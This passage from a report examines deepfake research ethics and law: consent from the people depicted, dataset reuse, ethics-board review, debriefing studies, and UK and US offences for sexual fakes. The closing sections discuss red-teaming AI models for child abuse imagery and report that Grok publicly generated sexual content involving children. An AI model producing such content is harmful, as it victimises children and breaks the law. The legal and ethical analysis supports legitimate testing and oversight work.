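The cheapest method is to reuse somebody else's collection. Narang and colleagues took the real photographs for their million-image dataset from five older ones, including collections made for studying emotions and social relationships. They then had editing programs change the scenes, sometimes by altering a person's appearance or expression. Their ethics statement reports voluntary participation, fair pay and ethics approval for the people who annotated and rated the images. For the photographs themselves,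 it points to public licences. But the person who licenses a photograph is normally the photographer, who may never have asked the people in it. (Ethics boards may not ask either, since the US definition of a human subject largely concerns people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use.)

SynthForensics, a 2026 collection of fully generated videos, shows what happens to consent when footage is reused repeatedly. Leotta and colleagues started from the 1,000 YouTube videos in FaceForensics++ and 363 of Google's actor videos. For the fakes that begin with a still image, annotators picked a frame from each source video, preferring large, sharp, front-facing faces, and seven generators each animated it. This produced 7,000 new fakes of people from YouTube and 2,541 of Google's actors. The team screened its written descriptions, but that screening does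 not address the face in a starting frame. In their discussion of possible harms, the researchers acknowledge that these videos show real people in scenes they "did not actually perform".

Google's actors knew that they were helping with deepfake research, while the people in the YouTube videos had not agreed to take part. In 2019, however, that research mostly meant altering the face in an existing recording, not generating several seconds of behaviour from a single still. Whether the actors' agreement covers this second use depends on its wording, which a later team can check only if the agreement is distributed with the files.

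Both source collections allow only non-commercial research, and Leotta and colleagues kept that restriction. A licence only sets out what the distributor lets other people do with the files. It does not show that the people depicted consented, and a distributor who never had their consent cannot pass it on.

The team could have animated only Google's actors. Each fake would still have had a matching real video, but the team would have lost nearly three quarters of the animated clips and much of their variety. It could also have used starting frames of invented people, but then it would have had no real footage of the same faces for comparison. In the team's favour, the YouTube videos were already widely used in research, and annotators checked every fake for ethical problems. Someone who counts only harm could accept that defence. For Kirkpatrick, it would not answer the complaint, which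 is about whose decision it was.

Leotta and colleagues plan further releases as better generators become available. If they keep the same sources, each new model that can animate a still image will add as many as 1,000 fakes of people who appeared on YouTube and had no other part in the project.

### What a person should be agreeing to

Kirkpatrick discusses a case in which someone recreates a pornographic actor's published scene frame by frame, using a body double and a face swap. The fake reveals nothing new and does not misrepresent what the actor did, but it still exceeds the actor's consent, because the actor agreed to give one performance, not to supply material for others. For the same reason, "I agree to the use of my likeness for research" is too vague for a consent form.

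People first need to know what the fake will show them saying or doing. The Israeli company D-ID animated pictures of women killed by domestic violence for a public campaign. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) report in *From Principles to Practices* that the company spoke to the victims' immediate families and let them help write the scripts, so the families could approve the words as well as the use of a face. Nobody can approve every clip in a dataset of 100,000, so consent for a dataset that size has to rely on a list of what the clips will not show, such as sexual content, crimes or political endorsements.

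Later uses are harder to specify because the researchers don't know them yet. Leotta and colleagues note that their matched pairs of real and fake videos, showing the same face, may be useful for research other than deepfake detection. But someone who is glad to help detect deepfakes may not want to help improve facial recognition or appear in the output of a future generator. A consent form can offer these uses as separate choices. It can also set out who may receive copies, whether they may pass them on, and whether the person's face may appear in papers and talks. Restricting access to a dataset gives its subjects little privacy if the published paper prints their faces as examples.

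If someone in FaceForensics++ withdraws consent and its maintainers delete the video, SynthForensics will still contain seven animated fakes of that person in four compression versions each, or 28 files. Leotta and colleagues should be able to find these files, because they publish a record of how they made each one. The hosting site also logs everyone who accepts the terms, so they could ask downloaders to delete their copies. But the terms don't oblige anyone to comply. Users promise only to keep to non-commercial research, cite the sources, not redistribute the data and report misuse. The maintainers can cut off a user who breaks these terms, but this doesn't remove copies the user has already downloaded. Requiring users to delete a person's files on request would add little burden.

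Trained models need separate treatment. A detector trained partly on someone's face cannot produce a picture of it, so retraining the detector without that person's data would take a lot of work for little benefit to them. A voice clone, however, can be used to make new fakes for as long as anyone has a copy, so it should be deleted first.

In an honest consent form, researchers would promise complete withdrawal to anyone who asks by a stated date before release. For later requests, they would promise to remove the person from the master copy and all later versions and to notify known downloaders, while stating plainly that some copies will survive.

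### Politicians, satire, the dead and children

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, media organisations and civil society groups, published voluntary rules for synthetic media in 2023 and asked supporters to describe how they applied them. In a report for the coalition, Leibowicz and Cardona draw on eleven of these accounts and advise makers to seek consent whenever they directly use a real person's likeness. The human rights group WITNESS wanted the rules to recommend consent for people in a system's input as well as its output, which would include the person whose body appears under a swapped face. It did not want consent to be compulsory, because consent is sometimes impossible to obtain or irrelevant. The organisations wrote their own accounts, and none of the eleven concerns a detection dataset or a psychology experiment, so they are better evidence of what careful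 organisations say they do than of what researchers do.

Politicians are the main group whose consent researchers might not need. People who seek power over others have to put up with scrutiny and mockery, and WITNESS notes that democracies generally give politicians less control over their likeness than private citizens have. Voters also need to understand fakes of politicians more than most other fakes. If politicians could veto the research, scientists could study only fakes of those who didn't object.

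This argument is good but limited. The freedom to criticise politicians is a freedom to say things about them, whereas a convincing fake makes them appear to say things they never said. The public also has an interest in the findings, but seldom in the use of a particular politician's face. The argument therefore works only when no other face would give the same result. It supports a closed experiment much better than it supports publishing the clip, because a published clip might damage a candidate's reputation with false statements, which Partnership on AI's rules classify as harmful.

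Satirists have a stronger claim to depict people without their consent. Leibowicz and Cardona suggest that they consider how powerful the target is, whether the target is a public or private figure, and what unintended harm could follow. They compare a real robocall, which used a fake Joe Biden to mislead voters about voting, with an imaginary video in which a fake Biden makes fun of his own gaffes. If the video mentioned how to vote, it could be a joke or a disguised attempt to mislead voters. Kirkpatrick's theory allows crude cartoons but seems to imply that realistic satirical deepfakes are wrong, which will be hard to accept in countries where impressions are popular. Researchers can't use the satirist's justification, because a satirist usually wants the audience to get the joke, while an experiment on deception fails if participants recognize the fake.

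The dead can't consent, though some leave instructions. The actor Robin Williams's will bars commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death. Otherwise, the usual practice is to ask those closest to the person. De Ruiter recommends the next of kin, who are best placed to judge what the person would have wanted. Salvador Dalí left no surviving relatives, so the Dalí Foundation in Spain authorised the deepfake that greets visitors to his museum in Florida. The Mexican group Propuesta Cívica took a similar approach when it made a deepfake of Javier Valdez, a murdered journalist. The group also used archive footage, and Leibowicz and Cardona wonder whether an archive could ever give permission on behalf of the people in its films. They suggest that archives ask contributors about such permission when material comes in, which would help future researchers but wouldn't cover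 people in material the archives already hold.

Relatives of the dead disagree with one another, and some stand to gain money. They also can't authorise everything. Benn points out that a proxy may consent to medical treatment for an unconscious patient but not to pornography of them, and the same surely applies after death.

The public-interest argument mostly does not apply to private individuals. They have not sought power, and they have fewer ways to rebut a fake that leaks. A schoolteacher, unlike a politician, may be unable to call a press conference and may not have hours of genuine speeches to compare with the clip.

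Children can't give valid consent to sexual images, and Benn argues that their parents can't give it for them. No research purpose changes that, even setting aside the criminal law. Parents can consent to some other uses, which might include recording a few sentences of their child's speech to help train a detector for fake voices. The dataset may well still exist when the child is old enough to consent, so the team should plan to ask them then. Sexual fakes of adults need specific consent from everyone whose face or body the maker uses, and working in pornography does not count as that consent.

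### The politician, an actor or an invention

The imaginary team could ask the politician for consent. If the politician agrees, the team can run the most realistic study available, because participants already know the face and have held opinions about the politician for years. But the team loses some control over the experiment. The politician will want to see the script and is more likely to approve a dull statement than a damaging one, so the team may find a weak effect only because the clip was weak. If only one party's politicians agree, the results may not hold for the other party's voters. And if the politician's office mentions the project publicly, some participants will arrive already knowing what to look for.

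The team should also be wary of a politician who is too keen to take part. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose campaign secretly orders a fake recording of the politician attacking a minority, to win votes while the politician denies saying it. The fake is wrong even though everyone depicted has consented. A retired politician with no election to win might be a better choice, although voters may feel less strongly about someone who has left office.

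A consenting actor could play a candidate instead. The actor can record some statements for real while the team fakes others, which would be hard to arrange with a sitting politician. Participants then judge genuine and fake clips of the same person in the same room and light, a comparison the team needs to measure discernment, the ability to tell real from fake. The team could also show participants several genuine clips over a week so that they form an opinion of the candidate before they see the fake, although this is a poor substitute for party loyalty. If a clip leaks, it will show a real person saying something ugly, and the consent form has to cover that risk.

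Inventing the politician is the easiest option, and nobody's consent is needed. A generated face may resemble a real person by chance, but that alone doesn't make it a depiction of them. Benn discusses Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail doesn't depict Churchill, because nothing connects it to him. Viewers can't tell whether a resemblance is accidental, so the team should still search for lookalikes and for real people with the candidate's name. The larger drawback is that the study could exaggerate how much deepfakes change minds. Participants who know nothing else about a candidate have only the clip to go on, so it may sway them more than a fake of someone they have supported for ten years.

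The team should therefore approach real politicians only if it is studying opinions that voters already hold. It should then ask several politicians from more than one party for consent and depict only those who give it.

If they all refuse, the team has a weak public-interest case for going ahead anyway. The clip would have to be a mild misstatement of policy, with nothing about voting procedures or anyone's private life. The team would show it only in closed sessions, tell participants the truth immediately afterwards, and then destroy both the clip and the voice clone. It would also have to drop its plan to publish the clip, because it couldn't debrief strangers who found it online. Kirkpatrick would say that the team had still wronged the politician.

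## What ethics review covers when fakes are shown to participants

The imaginary team has to take its plan to an ethics board before it recruits any of its 1,000 participants, no matter who appears in the clip. The board will ask many questions about the participants but may not ask any about the politician.

### What a board checks

American boards follow the Common Rule, regulations that the Defense Department and 19 other federal agencies apply to research they conduct or fund. Many universities apply it to their other research too. Its principles date from the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which researchers let Black men with syphilis believe they were being treated when they were not. A board therefore considers the risks to participants, whether the knowledge the study is likely to produce justifies those risks, how the researchers choose participants, and what participants agree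 to beforehand.

Consent is difficult in a deepfake experiment because the measurement usually depends on participants not knowing which clips are fake. *Unringing the bell*, a paper on false-memory experiments, warns that people who learn that researchers have deceived them may trust science less.

US ethics boards can let researchers withhold information if the risk is minimal, the study couldn't practicably be done otherwise, and participants' rights and welfare aren't harmed. They usually expect researchers to debrief participants afterward. Researchers can also ask participants in advance to agree to be misled about something, without saying what. This respects participants' choice better but makes them wary.

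By these standards, many deepfake experiments look harmless. MIT's board exempted the experiments in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* as a "Benign Behavioral Intervention", a category for brief, harmless tasks that people have agreed to do. For most of the experiments, the consent statement named the project, Detect Fakes, so participants knew what to look for.

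Studies with children need more care. *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination* included middle-school pupils, and the researchers obtained approval from three boards, agreement from the schools and consent from parents. The results indicated that people who see deepfakes repeatedly can become more susceptible to later ones, so taking part could slightly harm participants.

These safeguards all protect viewers. Boards deliberately leave out later victims and the wider public because, under the Common Rule, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. The board is therefore not responsible for considering whether a fraudster might use the team's voice-cloning code to rob someone, or whether voters might lose trust in recordings, though its responsibility to the politician is less clear.

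### Whether the politician is a human subject

The Social Security Administration, one of the agencies that follow the Common Rule, counts a living person as a human subject if a researcher obtains information or biological samples by intervening in the person's life or interacting with them, and then uses or studies that material. A living person also counts if a researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information" about them. Dead people depicted in deepfakes are not human subjects under this definition.

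The 1,000 participants are human subjects because the team shows them a clip and records their answers. The team makes the clip from existing recordings of a politician, so the politician is a human subject only if the clip involves identifiable private information. According to the Department of Energy's *Human Subject(s)* entry, private information includes behaviour in a context where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording. The Common Rule also protects information that someone provides for a particular purpose and expects to stay confidential, such as a medical record, but a televised speech fits neither category.

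Nishimura (2023), in *Human Subjects Protection in the Era of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfake work is human subjects research and that institutions have failed to treat it that way. Deepfakes are made from faces and voices, which identify people better than almost anything else and, unlike a credit card, cannot be replaced. Nishimura reads the Common Rule as covering research that uses identifiable data about living people, so developers would need informed consent from the people in their datasets, and a board would have to review the work.

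Nishimura's main example is military. In 2022 US Special Operations Command asked suppliers for "next generation" deepfake technology to use in influence operations abroad. That year the Air Force's research laboratory awarded the company DeepMedia the first of four contracts for deepfake detection and translation. DeepMedia said its datasets contained more than a million faces, images and voices. It also invited the public to upload videos to its apps for dubbing into other languages. When Nishimura wrote, DeepMedia had not published a privacy policy for itself or the apps.

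Under Nishimura's proposal, DeepMedia would have to keep records of what it told the people in its datasets and what they agreed to. The laboratory's ethics board would then review those records as if the laboratory had collected the data itself. Nishimura also cites a federal statute that bars the Defense Department from funding human subjects research without informed consent.

The main legal objection is that Nishimura describes the Common Rule as covering "personally identifiable information", when the rule covers only identifiable information that is also private. A face in a YouTube video is identifiable but seldom private in the rule's sense. The rule also exempts research that reuses publicly available identifiable information. The YouTube videos in FaceForensics++ would probably fall outside the rule on both grounds.

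Nishimura's argument is stronger for paid actors, whom researchers deal with directly, and for people who used the dubbing apps. If DeepMedia trained its models on those users' uploads, it used footage they had supplied for another purpose and might reasonably have expected to stay confidential.

One word in the definition, "generate", might help Nishimura. A fake recording of a politician taking a bribe in a hotel room appears to reveal something private, but the meeting never happened, so it is hard to call the clip information about the politician. Read literally, the rule doesn't protect a politician against an invented confession, although it does protect their real medical records. Nishimura accepts that the regulations weren't written with deepfakes in mind.

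The funding statute has a similar problem. It concerns research on a human being "as an experimental subject", which more naturally describes someone researchers try something on than someone whose photograph is in a training set.

Nishimura thinks the extra paperwork would be minor but admits that American developers could lose access to data that adversaries use freely, which might weaken the Americans' detectors. Footage of paid actors, like Facebook's, could replace much of this data, but not footage of the foreign leaders whom a military detector may most need to recognise.

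Even if every agency accepted Nishimura's reading, people in datasets would be only partly protected, because the rule lets them give "broad consent" to future research on their data. Nishimura notes that an actor might agree to help a company train its detector, and the company could then sell the footage to a government that wants to generate deepfakes, without anyone asking the actor again.

Nishimura also assumes that a believable deepfake takes hundreds or thousands of pictures of a person, which is no longer true. A team can now make one with very little data about the person, so a rule designed to control data collection does less to prevent it. Nishimura gives good reasons to change how boards treat depicted people, but is unconvincing about what the Common Rule already requires when the person depicted is a politician.

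### Two ethics statements from 2026

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, trained 524 people to recognise fake faces and tested 342 of them again five months later. A review group at the University of Cambridge's business school approved the experiments. Participants gave informed consent and received £5 for the main session, and the researchers removed disturbing pictures beforehand. The researchers also measured stress, which rose after one of the two kinds of training, but only from 2.36 to 2.38 on a five-point scale. Neither group showed a significant increase five months later.

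The participants were treated carefully, but the approval didn't cover everyone involved. Five unpaid volunteers labelled visible flaws in 500 fake faces without any ethics review, because Xinjiang University, which led that part of the work, did not require one for such low-risk studies. The fakes showed invented people, but the tests also included genuine photographs from a dataset of Flickr pictures, so strangers inspected real people's faces for signs that they were fake. It is hard to see much harm in this, but these were the only real people depicted in the experiment, and the ethics statement mentions them only by naming the dataset their pictures came from.

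Shahjahan and colleagues, who made existing detectors harder to fool, reported that they needed no board approval. They had used only public datasets and said the work involved no human subjects or personal information, although one dataset consists entirely of faces. Their university is in Canada, so the Common Rule doesn't bind it, but an American board would probably have agreed that no approval was needed.

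The researchers considered ethics at some length and listed six groups with a stake in the work, including victims of deepfake abuse, companies that build generators and people who attack detectors. They did not list the people whose photographs appear in datasets. In both papers, board review depended on whether the researchers had recruited participants, and using pictures of faces made no difference.

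### Whether debriefing undoes the harm

Boards often rely on debriefing to make deception acceptable, but *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* describes the evidence that it works as scant. The best results are encouraging. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news stories about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False memories and beliefs had declined, and small effects on people's health plans had disappeared. All of these people had been debriefed, so ordinary forgetting may explain some of the decline. But they were less likely to accept fake stories they had not seen before, which forgetting would not explain.

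Debriefing has also worked after deepfakes of real politicians. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream (2025)* describes making deepfakes about invented political scandals and testing them on 443 people. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that the targets included Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, and the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald. The fakes planted false memories and in some cases reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, although plain text often had similar effects. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in their beliefs or memories.

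These studies mostly test whether people still believe or remember something false, but a person can accept that a clip is fake and still think worse of whoever appears in it.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people disregard a video after reading that it is fake. For the first two experiments, they made a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seems to admit on hidden camera that he took a bribe. An actor performed the scene, and the researchers used face-swapping software to make a second version with another actor's face. In a control version, noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

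Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Afterwards, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 for "definitely not" to +3 for "definitely yes", with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

The first experiment had 175 participants. People who were warned before seeing the fake gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 for people who saw the control version. Of the 75 people warned, 52 agreed that the video was a deepfake. Those 52 also gave an average rating of 0.87, and 28 of them relied on what Carter said in the video to conclude that he was guilty.

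The second experiment had 275 participants and added a general warning that deepfakes exist, without reference to the video itself. The average guilt ratings were:

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Fake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The control group's average was −0.29. A specific warning therefore removed a good deal of the video's influence but far from all of it. The general warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much, though it did not make people more likely to think that the fake was fake. (Some participants read that a genuine video was a deepfake, and the researchers gave them a separate debriefing to correct this.)

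The third experiment, with 223 people in the UK, used a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. The researchers made the fake from three minutes of footage of an actor. The average rating was 1.04 among people who saw the fake after a warning and 2.00 among people who saw the real video without a warning. Half of the 30 people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on the confession.

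Clark and Lewandowsky caution that their framing of the task might explain some of this. John Carter does not exist, so participants were judging a fictional man from a video that was fake within the fiction. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, just as filmgoers don't think a murderer in a film is innocent because the film is made up. The groups were also fairly small, with 34 to 48 people each in the second experiment.

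*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* later reported a similar pattern in two experiments. A specific warning made an accusation video seem less reliable but only partly reduced its effect on judgements of guilt. Undermining the witness's credibility did not make the warning work better.

Clark and Lewandowsky treated the people in their videos well. The actors consented to the researchers publishing their pictures, and a fictional official has no reputation to lose. But results from a fictional official are harder to apply to real people. The imaginary team faces the same trade-off if it uses an actor.

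Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) used deepfakes of real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, published in *Communication Research*. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that the team recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021 and surveyed them three times over a week. Some watched a genuine political speech and others a fake. The American fake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the people who had stormed the US Capitol. The Dutch fake made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme speech against immigrants.

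Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politicians. Straight after the video, some participants saw a fact-check that refuted it point by point, much as a debriefing might. The fact-check made them even less likely to believe the fake but did not restore their opinion of the politician. Advice on spotting false news, given before the video, had almost no measurable effect.

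The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. In the United States, seeing the fake a second time increased the damage but did not make the claims more believable. The fakes were not state of the art, since voice actors had imitated the politicians and the pictures had small visible flaws. The words were also wildly out of character. The study therefore can't show how long a subtler fake would hurt someone.

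A few days of lower approval among 3,000 people probably did Pelosi no harm, but it could matter more to a local candidate in the week before a close election. According to Petrova, the researchers recommend running future tests during live campaigns, when participants would also be following the news. That would make the results more realistic, but even brief damage to the politician could then lose them votes. A review board that considers only the participants would have little reason to object to that timing.

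The imaginary team should run its study well away from an election. Its debriefing should say plainly that the politician never said the words in the clip. A week later, the team should ask participants whether they believe the clip and what they think of the politician, and compare their answers with those of people who never saw it. If participants still think worse of the politician, the team should contact them again with a fuller correction. This follow-up would protect the politician as well as check on the participants' welfare, which is the usual purpose of such surveys.

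### Funders, conferences and journals

Funders can intervene earliest, by refusing to pay for a project or attaching conditions to the money, even when the project builds a generator and never recruits a participant. The Defense Department's consent statute is one such condition, but it covers only human subjects, and it is unclear whether that includes the people in a dataset.

Conferences review the work much later. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. One checklist question is whether authors describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as image generators or scraped datasets. Another covers risks to study participants and approval by an ethics board. Authors can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and a justified "no" does not automatically lead to rejection.

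NeurIPS (2026) now also requires dataset submissions to its Evaluations and Datasets Track to include machine-readable information about how the creators made the dataset, its limitations and its intended use. This could help a later team find out whether the faces came from paid actors or from YouTube, but it does not require the creators to have asked the people depicted for permission.

The checklist from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to major conferences on language technology, suggests remedies such as gated release, publishing defences alongside attacks, and ways to monitor misuse.

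USENIX Security, a computer security conference, requires a fuller discussion. In their ethics section, for example, Shahjahan and colleagues identify who might suffer and how, describe what they did to reduce the risks, and explain why they published anyway. They also acknowledge that attackers could study their improved detectors to learn how to evade them.

The weakness of this system is that researchers assess themselves. Shahjahan and colleagues state in their ethics section that the paper introduces no new attack methods. But elsewhere they describe a preliminary experiment in which they altered fakes to match genuine images on a statistic their detectors rely on, which reduced one detector's ability to catch fakes by about 30%. Attacking one's own defence is good practice, and the paper describes the experiment only briefly, but someone who read only the ethics section would not learn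 about it. An ethics statement is not much of a check unless reviewers compare it with the rest of the paper.

A conference can demand changes or reject the paper, which may persuade authors to withhold a model or dataset. But by then participants have seen the fake, and the authors may already have posted the paper online. Journals also review the work too late to prevent this, but they can ask for proof of ethics approval and for consent from people whose faces appear in print. Clark and Lewandowsky's article reports both. A journal can refuse to print a still from the imaginary team's clip, but it can't stop the team from posting the clip on its own website.

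A company that builds a generator with its own money and tests it without participants may face none of these checks. It also does not need to satisfy a reviewer if it publishes the model on its own site.

### Whether deepfakes need their own framework

Nishimura's proposal would not require a new law. The Defense Department would explicitly classify deepfake technology as human subjects research and publish guidance on consent. It would add definitions to its purchasing process so that contractors know when an ethics board must review their work, and its human-research office would help shape its strategy for responsible AI. The proposal's main advantage is that ethics boards already exist and can stop a study before it starts.

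But classification alone would not give boards a sensible way to review a dataset of a million faces. It also would not change the rule that keeps them from considering long-range effects, so they would still have little to say about a dangerous release.

A separate committee for deepfake research could consider the depicted people, the viewers and the release plan together. But it would have trouble deciding which projects to review, because "deepfake" is a loose term. It might spend its time on a journalist cloning his own voice and miss a general video model that can depict anyone. It would also duplicate the existing review of participants.

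It would be simpler to add a question to the forms that boards, funders and conferences already use, asking whether the project shows an identifiable real person doing or saying something they never did or said. A team that answers yes would have to explain whether the person agreed, who will receive the clip and how the team would respond to a leak. If participants will see the clip, the team would also have to explain how it will check that their opinion of the person recovers.

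This question depends on what the fake shows, so it would apply even when the source material is public and the maker needs only one photograph. It would cover the imaginary team's politician and the YouTube users whom Leotta and colleagues animated. Clark and Lewandowsky could have answered it in a sentence. Boards could start asking it without any change to the Common Rule. Projects without participants would still bypass the boards, so funders and conferences would have to ask it too. Funders are better placed than conferences because they can ask before anyone makes the fake.

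## When making a research fake is a crime

A study can satisfy an ethics board and still break the law. Sexual fakes carry the greatest legal risk. Making some of them is a crime even if nobody else ever sees them, and a research purpose is often no defence. Faking a clip of a politician giving a speech about taxes is seldom a crime, and legal trouble usually starts when the team shows or publishes it.

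### Sexual fakes in the UK

UK law treats AI-generated child sexual abuse images much like photographs of such abuse. It is a crime to make, possess or distribute them, even for someone testing a model's safeguards. In November 2025 Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted if they created illegal images during a test (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

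Until February 2026, the law in England and Wales punished sharing fake intimate images of adults but not making them. On 6 February, the Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force the offences of creating such an image without the person's consent and of requesting one. Öhman's imaginary stranger, who makes a pornographic deepfake that nobody else will ever see, would now be committing a crime there. So would a researcher who hires somebody else to make the fake. Defendants can try to prove that they had a reasonable excuse, but a researcher who relies on this won't find out whether a court agrees until after being charged.

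Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool, whether a program, a file or an online service, intended for producing child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The section had not come into force by late August 2026. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, it targets offenders who adapt models for abuse and will not criminalise developers whose models others misuse.

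Once Section 72 is in force, a British team that audits models without generating images could still commit an offence by keeping abuse-specialised files to check its method. The team would be wise to leave such files with authorised organisations, as Suriyakumar and colleagues did.

A similar offence, in section 99, has applied since 29 June 2026 to tools for making fake intimate images. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), calls them "nudification tools". The offence covers making, adapting and supplying a tool, but not possessing one, and the maximum sentence is three years. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the tool was for that use, so a developer's private intentions are not decisive. Developers have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool on anyone without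 consent.

A laboratory's general face-swapping program probably falls outside section 99, but the section could cover a version the team has adapted to produce nudes for a detector's training set. A team that then put that version online without any controls would struggle to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps.

Neither tool offence has a general defence for research. Both have defences for the intelligence agencies, for people who work for or assist the communications regulator Ofcom on online safety, and for anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Parliament wrote a broader defence into another part of the same Act, under which people charged with possessing pornographic images of strangulation can defend themselves by proving a "legitimate reason" for having them.

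A team that builds detectors might reasonably argue that its work helps prevent crime, but it would have to prove this in court. The section 72 offence already has a crime-prevention defence, but ministers apparently didn't think it protected testers enough, since they included the offence in a new scheme to protect them. A British university also can't avoid either tool offence by doing the work overseas, because both apply to UK nationals and organisations abroad.

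### The UK's defence for authorised testers

Sections 111 and 112 of the Act let the Secretary of State, a senior minister, create a defence for people the government has authorised to test technology. The bill originally limited the defence to tests of tools for making child abuse images. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes changes that extended it to extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images, and other kinds of child abuse content, such as advice on grooming. The reason was that developers can't tell when their safeguards fail if the law stops them from trying to get past those safeguards.

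Under the Act, testers must be trying to find out whether somebody has made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material, or whether the technology can produce it. This would cover testing an ordinary commercial image generator or examining a file seized from an offender. It doesn't obviously cover making illegal fakes to train a detector, and it certainly doesn't cover showing them to participants to measure their reactions. Of the main reasons researchers have for making deepfakes, only testing AI models clearly qualifies.

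The Act doesn't limit authorisation to particular kinds of organisation. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives AI developers and charities as examples. One such charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, works to remove child abuse images from the internet. It welcomed the plan in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) and expects to be among the authorised testers. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, in which the Home Office explained the power to Parliament, adds government staff and refers more generally to organisations with a legitimate need to test. None of these documents mentions universities, but the Act doesn't exclude them.

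The detailed conditions are still to come. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design them, so that sensitive data stays protected, illegal content doesn't leak and the people doing the tests get support. Ministers will be able to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine, and charge fees to recover the cost of approving and monitoring testers. Such a fee could put off a small university group, though a large AI company would hardly notice it.

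The power to create the defence took effect on 29 June 2026, but no one can use the defence until ministers write regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations yet. Once the regulations are in place, ministers can authorise individual testers without a parliamentary vote. The Home Office argued that this flexibility is necessary because AI changes quickly and a delay in approving a new tester could leave dangerous tools unexamined.

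Parliament's list of offences to which the defence can apply includes creating, requesting and sharing fake intimate images, but it omits the section 99 offence of making or supplying a tool for producing them. This won't affect authorised testers who only use such a tool. But testers who adapt one for an experiment, or send it to colleagues at another laboratory, would have to rely on section 99's own defences. The omission may be an oversight. One reason the memorandum gave for letting ministers amend the list, with Parliament's approval, was that later legislation might accidentally fail to update it.

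Authorising testers in advance is a sensible way to handle material this dangerous. The government can check who the testers are and how they will store what they make, and testers know before they begin whether their work is legal. The disadvantage is that ministers choose who may look for failures. A university group needs the government's permission even if it wants to embarrass a company or show that the government's favoured safeguards don't work.

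### A university team without authorisation

For now, a British university team has no more legal protection than any other member of the public, even with ethics approval. It should not prompt a model for child abuse images to see whether the model refuses, however carefully it plans to delete the results.

The team still has lawful options. It can study fake intimate images of adults who consent to take part, because the offence of creating them applies only without consent (although some extreme pornography is illegal to possess even with consent). It can offer to help Ofcom with its online safety work, since the defences to the two tool offences cover people who assist the regulator. It could also send its methods to an authorised organisation to run, once any exist. Whether university staff could take part in those tests will depend on the conditions ministers set.

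### The United States

In September 2025, American federal law did not protect companies or researchers who wanted to test whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports the views of Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who had co-written a study of the problem that July. Pfefferkorn found that the law hinders red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a malicious user might. A company that wants a safer model may risk prosecution for testing the one it has, and this risk does not deter offenders from attacking the same model.

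The child-safety organisation Thorn said its engineers can't store or review abuse material, so when one of their models performs badly they have to wait for feedback from partners who can. A senior engineer there said that Thorn would do more red teaming if it could tell which parts were legally risky. This is only one organisation's experience, and some testing does go on. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material. But few companies discuss such work publicly, possibly because they fear the legal consequences, so outsiders can't tell how much of it happens or how good it is.

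Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow safe harbour, a law that would protect good-faith testers who meet set conditions. The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute them. It did something similar in 2022 for good-faith security researchers, who had feared charges under the main federal hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw the letter, as President Trump revoked President Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. A company could also negotiate its own agreement with the department, though Pfefferkorn points out that this would not scale.

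Some states have made their own exceptions. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law against possessing child sexual abuse material. Stricter federal law still applies there, so a tester who is exempt under state law could face federal charges. The exception is therefore useful mainly as a model for Congress.

The proposal became more urgent in January 2026 because Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had publicly generated sexual content, some of it involving children, as a speaker recalled during the Lords debate in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*. Pfefferkorn renewed the call for a narrow safe harbour after the scandal. Such a law would help companies that want to test their models but are afraid to. It would not make careless companies test theirs, so it could not replace a duty to release safe products.

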